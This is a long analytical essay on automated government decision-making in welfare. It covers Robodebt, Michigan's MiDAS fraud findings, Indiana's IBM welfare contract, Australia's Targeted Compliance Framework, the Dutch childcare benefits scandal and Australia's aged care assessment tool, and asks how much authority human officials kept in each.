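The study uses the organisational limits framework, which earlier researchers had applied to a plane crash. The framework describes four kinds of limits beyond which an organisation becomes unreliable. Cognitive limits concern what people can foresee, remember and interpret. Managerial limits come from budgets, policies and job descriptions. Technological limits come from the design and capacity of the software and its data. Environmental limits come from outside the organisation, for instance from the law. Exceeding one limit can push an organisation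 past another. In the Robodebt case, a savings target narrowed what managers looked for, so they approved software that lacked the necessary data and removed the staff who might have made up for the missing data.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe four mechanisms. In the first, "directing change with limited vision", senior managers and ministers concentrated on recovering money and paid little attention to the programme's other possible effects. The second, "limiting sociotechnical agency", concerns caseworkers most directly. Staff lost the authority to handle unusual cases, which the software could not handle either. In terms of requisite variety, the department could now respond in fewer ways, although welfare recipients' working lives were as varied as before.

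The third mechanism, "dismissing destructive consequences", relies on escalation of commitment, or continuing to put resources into a failing course of action. People may do this to prove that their original decision was right, or because they will take greater risks to avoid a certain loss. Robodebt's managers also had figures that made the programme look successful. By the end of 2018, the department was claiming about A$865 million in savings from its income-matching measures, a total inflated by false debts that people had paid.

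Finally, in "generating a societal response", people outside the department organised, went to court and forced it to end Robodebt. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues compare Robodebt with My School, a website publishing Australian schools' test results, which stayed online despite public controversy and two Senate inquiries. They suggest that outside pressure ends a system only if the harm is severe enough to threaten the organisation running it, though two cases are too few to establish how severe that is.

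Documents that came out later support much of this account, but in light of them "limited vision" sounds too innocent. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues allow that managers may have been "unable or unwilling" to foresee the consequences, but officials knew of a legal objection and kept it out of a proposal, which is poorly described as a limit on foresight. Escalation of commitment also better explains why the government persisted after 2016 than why it went ahead in 2015, when there was no failing programme to defend.

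### What happened to the warnings

The first serious warnings came from the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, one official who met Human Services in October 2014 found the proposal laughable, and another thought it so bad that he wanted to swear. Neither said this to Human Services. A policy adviser wrote in November that averaging over a long period did not comply with the law, and that Social Services could not let a debt calculated this way reach a tribunal. An in-house lawyer agreed in December, but in more cautious terms. Nobody passed this advice to Human Services before Christmas.

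In July 2014, lawyers at Human Services also worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. The director who had asked about trusted data replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Another employee recalled a consensus that the risk of inaccurate debts already existed and that reviews and appeals dealt with it. This may have been true when caseworkers investigated 20,000 cases a year, but it did not follow that the same appeals would protect hundreds of thousands of people whose cases nobody had investigated.

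In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission found it not credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed in between.

The department also learned from its 2015 pilots that only about 40% of people made contact. If that response rate held, most debts would depend on averaging, because the software averaged the income of everyone who did not reply. The department did not properly evaluate the pilots before it went ahead.

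Once the letters went out, caseworkers had to explain debts that they could not always understand. Union members said managers had ignored the concerns they raised during the design. In February 2017, an employee named Taylor wrote to the head of the department because she feared that others were misleading the head. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Taylor warned of "a very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income and calculated debts.

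In January 2017, a senior manager circulated an email with the official explanation, drafted by specialists, that the method of calculating a debt had not changed. It also said that welfare recipients now had to provide information that the department used to get from employers. Both statements were true in a narrow sense, since the department used the same formula but no longer did the work that used to come before it. The manager later testified that she had suggested treating the public outcry as a major incident and re-examining the programme's assumptions, and that her superior had angrily refused.

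Human Services paused the online system that month to make improvements. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported many technical problems but was satisfied that the system produced accurate debts based on the available information. This is a weak test, because the debts were wrong due to missing information. Without her payslips, for example, the café worker's debt of A$5,525 would count as accurate.

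Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), in *Robodebt*, note that the Ombudsman had also excluded much of the programme, including its policy rationale, from his investigation. Officials gave him misleading explanations of the 2014 legal advice, and Human Services staff had considerable influence over the text of his report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. In June, a Senate committee with wider terms of reference called for the programme to be suspended until its basic faults had been fixed, but the government dismissed its findings.

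Meanwhile, some recipients went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn individual decisions. Tribunal members cancelled a number of debts, finding that averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services complied with each order, usually by obtaining other evidence, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, and for a long time it did not refer the decisions to Social Services, although the two departments' own rules required it to. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

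Appeals therefore corrected individual decisions quite well, but they did not lead to changes in the rule. In a manual process, a caseworker who loses an appeal may remember it when a similar file arrives. Robodebt had no caseworker who could learn this way, and its software would change only if a manager ordered it.

One decision did lead Social Services, in 2018, to ask outside solicitors whether averaging was lawful. Their draft advice in August was that it was not. Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it. The following year, a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated the debt from other evidence and arrived at zero, hoping to end the case instead of defending averaging and obtaining a ruling. A second challenge, by a recipient named Amato, ended in November 2019 when the government accepted a declaration that averaged tax data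 could not establish a debt. Shortly beforehand, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended ways to repair several of these broken connections. It said managers should consult frontline staff when they design a programme and respond to their feedback afterwards. The agency should identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and report them to senior officials, and the tribunal's successor should publish the important ones. The Commission also wanted senior executives to spend some time serving the public themselves.

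### Debts, refunds and settlements

Published totals for Robodebt differ, partly because they count different things. *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* uses figures from 2019 press coverage, which reported A$2 billion in debt notices to 700,000 people. Clarke and colleagues report that 433,000 people had debts and more than a million received letters. The larger press figures may include debts that the department could support with other evidence.

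The Royal Commission gives better figures for the final outcome. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In the 2021 class action judgment, Justice Bernard Murphy put total unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion and the amount collected at about A$751 million, so the refunds appear to be part of the A$1.751 billion and should not be added to it.

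The class action settlement of November 2020 is often valued at A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts that the government had already announced, and A$112 million was additional money for compensation and legal costs. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation to settle an appeal.

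The original budget measure, of which Robodebt was the largest part, was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Clarke and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the programme had instead cost about A$3 billion net. The department also had to take on many temporary workers to answer questions, because the website meant to replace them did not work well enough.

### Did removing caseworkers cause the harm?

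Robodebt's method of averaging wages was unlawful whether a caseworker or software applied it. If a caseworker had averaged the café worker's wages and sent her a bill, her real debt would have been the same as when the software sent it. This is the obvious objection to one popular reading of the affair, that a person was missing. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

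The older process offers some evidence that caseworkers limited the errors from averaging. Australian agencies had used averaging for more than 30 years, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that there were apparently few overestimates and even fewer complaints. Experienced staff looked for better evidence first, so they seldom needed to average. Some recipients also confirmed that the averaged figure matched what they had earned, which made the result much more reliable.

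A lack of complaints is a poor measure of accuracy. People who received a plausible debt from an official may have paid it without realising it was wrong. Nobody seems to have compared a random sample of the old averaged debts with payslips, so their error rate is unknown. The record does support the claim that the old process used averaging much less often.

A manual version of Robodebt in 2015 comes closest to separating the effect of the software from the effect of the rule. Services Australia, which succeeded Human Services, lists it as the first of the programme's four stages. Staff still carried out the interventions, but if a recipient did not respond, they could raise a debt from the tax data alone and no longer had to investigate first. No one properly evaluated the results, so we don't know how many false debts a manual process produced under the new rule. This stage shows only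 that the department gave up the old standard of evidence before it automated the work.

The later stages also count against the view that more people would have been enough. Between 2017 and 2019, the department rewrote its notices, gave staff more authority and sent some complex cases for manual processing. But it kept averaging income, and recipients still had to disprove the debt. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government counted 220,439 reviews under the first online system, before 2017, and 928,751 under its two successors. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the department had started to bring people back. Not every review led to a debt, but the programme clearly did not depend on the nearly unstaffed arrangement of late 2016.

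The change in volume is another rival explanation, since more cases produce more errors even if the quality of review stays the same. Even if caseworkers had averaged every income, at 20,000 files a year they would have needed almost five years to reach the 99,404 people who had averaged debts by January 2017. The type of case also changed. Caseworkers had picked the files most likely to contain a real overpayment, so the remaining mismatches probably included a larger share of people who owed nothing. Investigation mattered more for these people than for the old high-risk group, but their cases were not investigated.

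According to the union, the department had also lost many permanent employees and much of its technical capacity in the five years before the launch. Volume, policy and staffing all changed at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from each. The changes were also connected. The department had too few staff to investigate 783,000 cases a year, and it could not have counted on its savings if unanswered letters had produced no debts.

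A lawful rule could have prevented most of the false debts without bringing back any caseworkers. It would have made the software stop whenever it lacked fortnightly earnings, and either leave the case alone or queue it for investigation. This is the best argument that law and policy were mainly to blame, and it shows that the software itself explains little of what went wrong. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called the system "extremely rigid" because its rules stayed in place until people changed them. The people who could change them had received some or all of the 2014 advice, the pilot results, the tribunal decisions and the complaints.

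The removal of caseworkers better explains how one bad rule reached so many people. In the old process, an official had to look for evidence before raising every debt, and each investigation was a chance to discover that the annual figure was misleading. Under Robodebt, that chance came only if the recipient received the letter, understood it and could find the payslips. Caseworkers still noticed that debts were wrong, as their complaints to the union show, but the department had often left them without the authority to correct the errors.

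## Audits and inquiries into four other redesigned processes

Robodebt combined several changes, so the effect of removing caseworkers is hard to isolate. In four other redesigns, managers changed different things. Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud without requiring an official to agree. In Indiana, people still did much of the work, but nobody was responsible for a whole case. In a later Australian scheme, officials investigated each case and software then imposed the penalty. In the Netherlands, staff made every decision, but a model selected whose applications they examined.

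### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. The system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Deciding whether someone committed fraud is harder than any decision Robodebt's software had to make, because fraud depends on what the person knew when they filled in the form, and wage records don't contain that.

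The process did not require an official to judge that the particular person had committed fraud. The agency fined some innocent people tens of thousands of dollars. It did not say until autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. The following spring, state auditors reported that the agency also needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Claimants who do not know the reason for an accusation will struggle to point out mistakes in it, so the agency had weakened their ability to check the software as well as its own.

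The agency then reviewed its old fraud findings. The Associated Press (2017) reported that 93% of the findings made by the computer system were wrong.

The 93% error rate applies only to the system's accusations. It does not measure how much of the real fraud the system caught, because a review of accused people cannot find the guilty people whom the software missed.

A fraud finding can also be reversed for several reasons. In its May 2017 statement *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explains that a fraud finding cannot stand if there was no overpayment. In 0.5% of reversals, the state's hearing office had sent the case back to be reconsidered, which did not clear the person.

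Refunds are a poor measure of the harm, because a person who spent a year under a false accusation without paying anything received no refund. The agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases, often because it had not yet collected any of the penalty. By May it had paid out $722,093. By August it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

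The difference between the 93% and the reversal rate for cases in which staff took part can't simply be credited to the staff, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Suppose the software decides 1,000 cases in which the claimant never answered a letter, and 930 of those claimants are innocent. Staff get 1,000 cases in which the claimant wrote back and admitted to some undeclared wages, and 500 of those claimants are innocent because they misunderstood the form. If the staff approve every accusation without reading it, the reversal rates will be 93% and 50%, and the staff will seem to have prevented many errors though they corrected none. If managers instead send staff the most confusing cases, the comparison will make the staff look worse than they are.

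A fair test would take a single pool of cases and send a random half to staff. Staff might do much better than the software and still be wrong about half the people the agency accused.

Later auditors of the same agency counted errors that favoured claimants. The agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that auditors also found the agency had set fraud penalties too low about half the time because it had not programmed its fraud software correctly. Penalties were missing or inaccurate in 21 of 25 sampled cases (84%). If the sample was random, the true share is plausibly between about 65% and 94%.

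Anyone who read only these later audits would conclude that Michigan's software was too lenient. Auditors find the kinds of error they look for, and an agency that hears mostly about lost revenue has little reason to check for false accusations.

### Indiana's divided cases

In 2006, Indiana signed a $1.3 billion contract with IBM to privatise and automate the processing of applications for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. Call centres and task queues replaced individual caseworkers, so each piece of work went to whoever was free. Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled the contract in 2009.

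Suppose a mother applies for food stamps under such an arrangement. One worker records her payslips. Another takes her call, in which she explains that her landlord has died and her rent receipt will be late. A third, who never heard the call, finds that the receipt is missing and refuses the application. All three may have done their tasks correctly and attentively, but the office as a whole was not mindful.

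An agency could produce the same result as the Indiana system with paper files and a large enough mailroom, although courts and newspapers usually describe the system as automated and IBM's software did route the work.

Recipients challenged the system in court. Justia's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) reports that the Indiana Supreme Court found the notices refusing benefits explained too little and therefore violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The court also held that the state could refuse food stamps to applicants who failed to cooperate in establishing their eligibility, although the trial court had ruled otherwise. That rule makes sense when somebody knows the applicant, but in a divided process staff may be unable to tell from the screen whether an applicant ignored a request or the form got lost.

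The court agreed that the state owed one of the plaintiffs, Sheila Perdue, a reasonable accommodation for her disabilities. But it declined to rule that the state had to give her a caseworker, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2012). Applicants could insist on a proper explanation of a refusal, but not on having one person follow their case.

The state and IBM also sued each other. In 2016, the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that IBM had breached the contract but that the state still owed it nearly $50 million in fees (Associated Press, *IBM breached contract, but Indiana owes it $50 million*, 2016). Three years later, the court upheld damages of $128 million for the state, which left IBM owing more than $70 million after the fees were deducted (Insurance Journal, 2019). These sums reflect what each party owed the other under the contract and can't be used to work out how many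 families wrongly lost their benefits, although they are sometimes taken as a measure of how badly the redesign failed.

The federal government measures errors in food stamps, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. Its payment error rate covers both overpayments and underpayments. Dubois County Free Press' *Explaining SNAP, Medicaid error rates* attributes most of the errors to misread rules, typing mistakes or missing paperwork rather than fraud. Indiana's rate was 9.52% in 2024 and 9.77% in 2025, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indiana SNAP payment error rate rises* (2026). The IBM contract had ended some fifteen years earlier, so a rate of nearly 10% is possible without it.

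The payment error rate has a worse defect as a measure of the Indiana redesign. It covers only the amounts that households receive, so it does not rise when the state wrongly turns a family away. An agency could even lower its rate by refusing complicated applications, because those are where it is most likely to get the amount wrong.

Enrolment figures are better evidence than a reversal rate, because they also reflect people who gave up and never appealed. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Derek Wu and Meyer, 2023) treats the contract as a natural experiment, because IBM processed applications remotely for only two-thirds of Indiana's counties. If enrolment falls in those counties relative to the others, the redesign is a likely cause. This comparison measures the combined effect of the redesign, so it cannot separate the loss of caseworkers from an overloaded telephone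 line.

In *Caseworkers vs. Computers*, Eubanks (2013) regards Indiana as an example of the hazards of replacing caseworkers with automated systems. But she also writes that these systems can, at best, spare people the judgement, stigma and invasions of privacy that often come with having a caseworker.

### Australia's cancelled jobseeker payments

In July 2018, while Robodebt was still running, Australia began using a penalty system called the Targeted Compliance Framework. Officials remained part of the process but did not make the decision that the law gave them.

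People on unemployment payments must meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. If they don't, they get demerit points, mostly from the private employment service providers that supervise them. After five demerits, Services Australia interviews them to check whether they are capable of meeting their requirements. If it decides they are, they enter the framework's Penalty Zone, where they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. The third cancels the payment, and they have to reapply and wait four weeks.

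Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for a third failure had to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed one word in the law, so that the official "may" cancel it. In explaining the change, the government mentioned cases in which a penalty would serve no purpose. For example, someone might miss a morning appointment but turn up the same afternoon.

The software stayed as it was. Officials still investigated whether there was a reasonable excuse, and if they found none, they recorded the failure. The system then cancelled the payment at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that the law required a further decision, that the system did not allow for one, and that officials did not make it either. In the Ombudsman's opinion, the cancellations were therefore contrary to law. (An Ombudsman's opinion is not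 a court ruling, but both agencies accepted the recommendations addressed to them.)

In this case, Parliament added a step that the agencies did not build, whereas Centrelink's managers removed an existing one in 2016. The screen and the investigation had matched the law in March 2022, but they stayed the same and no longer matched it in May.

The Ombudsman found that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, thought the amendment merely described existing practice. Its policy team assumed that its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, and its lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording required. In April 2021, a year before the change from "must" to "may" took effect, Services Australia saw a draft and asked for details about the change, calling a meeting "critically important". The two agencies met within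 days, and the department then wrote that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work.

Quality checks did not catch the error afterwards. Services Australia had a system for checking whether its decisions followed the law, but the people who ran it also assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Outside lawyers spotted the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 but kept cancelling payments until July.

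The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report published in December, puts the total at 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. This count is unusually solid because it includes the cancellations made under one provision between two dates, and nobody has to judge the merits of each case to know that the official skipped a required decision.

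For the same reason, it cannot show how many people would have kept their payments if somebody had considered their circumstances. The department reviewed the cases. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases and paid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. But these figures do not establish how many cancellations were wrong, because the Ombudsman found the review unfair. People had to track down old information to support a further claim, although the agencies had made the error.

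First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service over roughly the same period. The automatic step cancelled the payment of everyone whose failure an official had recorded, so the difference probably arose earlier, in who collected demerits and whose excuses officials accepted. Discretion at the cancellation step would still have given officials one more chance to notice the difference. About 24% of the people affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with reading, that an official might have weighed.

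Some of the second report's findings suggest that a real decision would have changed some outcomes. Services Australia officials, who could reach a different result, often found that people whom providers had passed on to them could not meet their requirements, and sent them back to the start with no demerits. But the officials were answering a different question about a different group, so their overturn rate cannot simply be applied to the 964.

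The figure of 964 also leaves out other failures. Earlier programming errors had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and another 45 people had payments cancelled automatically under a separate provision after a decision to pause. Deloitte reviewed the computer system for the department and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

In late 2025, the government announced A$44 million for the framework, largely for "human decision-makers", according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). On 19 October 2026, the department announced that cancellations would return a week later. The Antipoverty Centre, which sits on the department's advisory panel for the framework, objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that the department had not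 shown how its new process would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. It puts cancellations at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause, a figure that must cover far more than the provision to which the Ombudsman's figure of 964 relates. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the penalties have since resumed.

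Extra decision-makers will help only if the process waits for them. In 2022, officials were already part of the process, but the software cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded a failure.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials had more authority than officials in the other cases. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's checks and repayment demands had devastating consequences for some families. The tax authority also used a discriminatory algorithm, which people often wrongly blame for these consequences.

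The algorithm was a risk classification model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. The benefits service, then part of the tax authority, ran it every month from April 2013 to November 2019 and sent the highest-scoring applications for childcare and rent benefit to staff. The model did not decide who was entitled to a benefit. Staff checked each selected application against the legal requirements and decided for themselves, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the service's own study of what happened after selection.

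A new applicant selected for a check got no money until a member of staff had finished it, even if the application was correct. The model gave higher risk scores to people with low incomes, as NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* reported, so they were more likely to face this delay. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticises the model on similar grounds, and DutchNews.nl (2021) quotes Amnesty's argument that using nationality revealed an assumption that people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud.

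It matters what reviewers knew about why the model had selected a case. A reviewer who saw the reason "low income" could tell that this was no evidence of a mistake, while one who saw only "high risk" would start out expecting to find something wrong without knowing what. Dienst Toeslagen examined the instructions that staff followed and 2,400 of their files, but it did not establish what they had been told about the reasons for selection. It found no reference to nationality in any of the files and reasonably took this as a sign that nationality had played no part in the manual review. The absence also means that a reviewer could not have learned from the file that nationality had contributed to its selection.

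The study mainly tested whether staff treated people more harshly if the model had selected them. It compared 1,200 model-selected cases with 1,200 that had reached staff in other ways. For childcare benefit, the comparison cases came from an older, simpler rule that picked out people who received large amounts. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable because staff had often recently checked the same people and did little further checking. The childcare figures are therefore more reliable.

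| Childcare benefit cases | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff telephoned the applicant or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Staff sent a reminder after no full reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Staff marked the person for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Objection or request for revision succeeded | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
| Person later recognised as a victim of the scandal | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

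Dienst Toeslagen found no sign that the model's cases fared worse than those selected by a simple rule about large benefits. Almost exactly the same share of each group later gained official recognition as victims, as the last row of the table shows.

The study has a weakness that favours this conclusion. In both groups, it sampled equal numbers of files for each outcome, such as benefits that staff had stopped, reduced or raised. Because this fixed the mix of outcomes in advance, the study can show whether staff telephoned people before stopping a benefit, but not whether they stopped benefits more often for people the model had selected. The service was also investigating itself, although two outside professors advised on the design and endorsed the report.

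Those professors also warned that the staff may have been needlessly harsh with everyone. The data on reminders support this warning. By law, staff had to send a letter asking for information, then a reminder, and could stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. In the childcare cases, staff sent a reminder to about a third of the model-selected people who had not fully replied, and to 7% of the others. In some parts of the service, the standard procedure was harsher than the law, because staff stopped the benefit in the same letter that reminded people to reply.

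The law and the courts also contributed. The service acknowledges that it applied the rules strictly until the end of 2019 and that this made selected people more likely to face a large correction. Appeals did not reliably help. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld judgments against parents and later had to examine its own conduct, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

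The model therefore caused harm mainly by unfairly selecting who would face this treatment. It did not make the treatment harsh. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected, about 5,500 are recognised victims of the scandal. A fairer model would have distributed the harm differently, and might have spared some of those people at the expense of others, but it would not have led to the reminders being sent.

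The service's success figures concealed this. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the cases that the model selected, but that rate doesn't show that the model was good at finding errors. When staff stop a benefit because a form is missing, without sending a reminder, that also counts as a correction and therefore as a hit for the model. In the 100 sampled childcare cases in which staff had stopped a model-selected benefit altogether, 30 people objected or asked for a revision and 21 of them succeeded, but it is unknown how many of the other 70 would have succeeded if they had done the same.

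### The four cases and the five conditions

The table compares the cases with the conditions for mindful involvement. The Michigan column covers only the fraud findings that software made alone. The Indiana column is based mostly on how the work was divided, because the court cases contain little about individual workers.

| Condition | Michigan | Indiana | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
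| Information | No official examined the finding | Scattered among several workers | Providers passed on too little | Reviewers had the file, but perhaps not the reason for selection |
| Time | No official's time allotted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though staff made few calls |
| Competence | Not used | Workers saw parts of cases | Officials did not use the new discretion | Unknown |
| Authority | None before the accusation | Probably limited to the task | Could accept an excuse, but not waive the penalty | Could decide the case, under strict rules |
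| Feedback | Came with the later mass review | Little reason for it to reach the right worker | Providers lacked regular feedback on overturned decisions | Successful objections did not soften the practice |

The cases differ most in how much authority officials had, and the Dutch case shows that authority alone is not enough. Dutch staff could telephone, send a reminder or approve the application. They could also mark a person so that every later change went to manual review, and their instructions let them decide when to do this. They marked people in well over a third of the childcare cases the model selected. Officials with discretion can use it to add checks as well as to drop them, especially if their managers worry more about fraud than about people wrongly losing their benefits.

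Feedback failed in different ways in all four cases. Information about errors existed in Michigan's appeals, in the question Services Australia asked about one word, and in successful Dutch objections. It either did not reach anyone who could change the process, or reached someone who did not act on it for years.

The evidence is thinnest on time and competence because auditors and judges work mainly from files, statutes and contracts. A file can show that nobody sent a reminder, but it rarely shows how much time the official had for the case, or whether she suspected a problem and did not act on it.

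## Aged care assessment in Australia: assessors who cannot change the result

Older Australians who want government-funded care at home first meet an assessor, usually in their own home. The assessor records their answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm uses those answers to set a funding level. Since 1 November 2025, neither the assessor nor the official who signs the decision has had the power to change that level. Unlike Robodebt, which cut caseworkers out of most cases, aged care assessment still involves people at nearly every step. It therefore comes close to isolating authority, one of the five conditions for mindful involvement.

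### From answers to a funding level

The home-care programme, Support at Home, began on the same day and has eight ongoing levels. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* puts annual funding at A$10,731 for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8. A result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

Assessors work for organisations under contract to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The department's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) distinguishes non-clinical assessors, who can do home support assessments, from clinical assessors, who can do comprehensive ones. Assessors enter the answers in an online portal or an app, or write them on a printed form and type them in later. The assessment tool includes 11 standard clinical instruments, such as tests of mobility and cognition, and assessors use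 whichever apply.

The algorithm then works in three layers, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails and guidance released under freedom of information. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their current help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

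The result is one of the eight levels, a place in the entry-level Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or a finding that the person isn't eligible for ongoing home support. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

In an internal email of October 2025, an official explained that the Aged Care Rules, the regulations under the Aged Care Act 2024, set out only the first two layers of the calculation. The Rules omit the third layer's regression equations, which give each factor a weight. An assessor using the Rules could therefore follow part of the calculation but could not reproduce it.

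### Who decides, and what they may change

The legal decision-maker is an official called an assessment delegate, who, according to the documents, approves access to care under section 65 of the Act and decides the funding level under section 78. But the delegate must follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department reads section 81-10 of those Rules as allowing only the level the tool produced.

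| What staff may want to do | Whether they can |
|---|---|
| Correct a wrong answer | Yes. After a decision, the delegate has 42 days to request a correction |
| Recommend residential care, or a short-term pathway such as end-of-life care | Yes, by overriding the tool and giving a reason |
| Move someone from level 3 to level 4 when the answers are correct | No |
| Change someone's priority | No |

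Without assessors and delegates, nobody would get a funding level, so by the test applied earlier to Centrelink, the software only supports the decision. But the test leaves open intermediate cases like this one, where the delegate has no influence on the amount once the assessment answers are correct, although the decision still needs the delegate's signature.

The department had changed what staff were allowed to do, but at the launch the software apparently did not enforce the restriction. The override function stayed in place for short-term and residential care, and if an assessor used it on a home support level, the system would only ask for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts.

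### Correcting an answer and overriding a result

Suppose a man of 84 lives alone after a stroke. He tells the assessor that he needs help in the shower, but the assessor mistakenly records that he can manage by himself, and the tool gives him level 3. The delegate compares the entry with the assessor's notes, finds the error and has it corrected. The tool now gives him level 4. This is not an override, because the tool has applied the same rules to a different answer.

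Now suppose that every answer is correct. The assessor thinks the man needs level 4 because the neighbour who checks on him every night is about to move away, but the form has no question that captures this. Running the tool again will still return level 3. Staff may recognise errors of this kind, but they can't correct them.

The assessor could still get him to level 4 by entering something false, such as that he can't feed himself. This would help him, but the care provider might plan for a problem he doesn't have. The department would also see that the assessor and the algorithm agreed, so it wouldn't learn about the missing question. How often assessors do this is unknown.

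A better way to edit answers would therefore help only people whose answers are wrong. HelloCare (2026), a trade news site, similarly complained in June of "a modest administrative fix" when families and clinicians wanted human judgement restored.

### How assessors lost the override

Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant, served on the working group that helped design the tool. HelloCare reports that she called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended. She is only one member, and the group's own papers would be better evidence. But her account is consistent with a May 2025 guide for the assessment workforce, which reportedly allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results (HelloCare, 2025).

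The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. That budget came out in May 2024, so the guide described a power that the government had decided to abolish about a year earlier.

In 2023, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing ran a three-month trial and collected 22,002 assessments. In a review released by the department, its consulting firm Taylor Fry wrote that it understood the model would undergo "substantial testing", and that the results would inform how far a human decision-maker kept the final say. Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it determined anyone's funding.

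Taylor Fry reviewed only the trial data and expressly left open whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. The data had gaps. Fewer than 3% of people completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

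Nobody seems to have tested the arrangement that began in November 2025, in which the final version of the tool set the level and staff could not change it. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the department cites the 22,000 assessments and more than 200,000 others from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. This is a lot of experience with the questions, but the Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The website Aged Care Guide reports evidence at Senate estimates that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout.

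In mid-October 2025, officials were still emailing about example scenarios for the guidance. On 31 October, the day before the new system started, the department released a revised manual and prepared talking points for telephone calls to assessment organisations. According to the talking points, the manual had "clarified" when staff could override the tool. Officials also prepared for a question that began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that assessors would still use their judgement when they completed the tool.

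### Consistency and limited money

The government has defended the arrangement on the same grounds. In *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, a Department of Health, Disability and Ageing transcript from 4 June 2026, aged care minister Sam Rae said a person always does the clinical part of the assessment. He said the automated part applies the rules, which "have to be the same for everyone". On this view, the assessor's answers determine the result, and an override would let people with the same needs receive different amounts.

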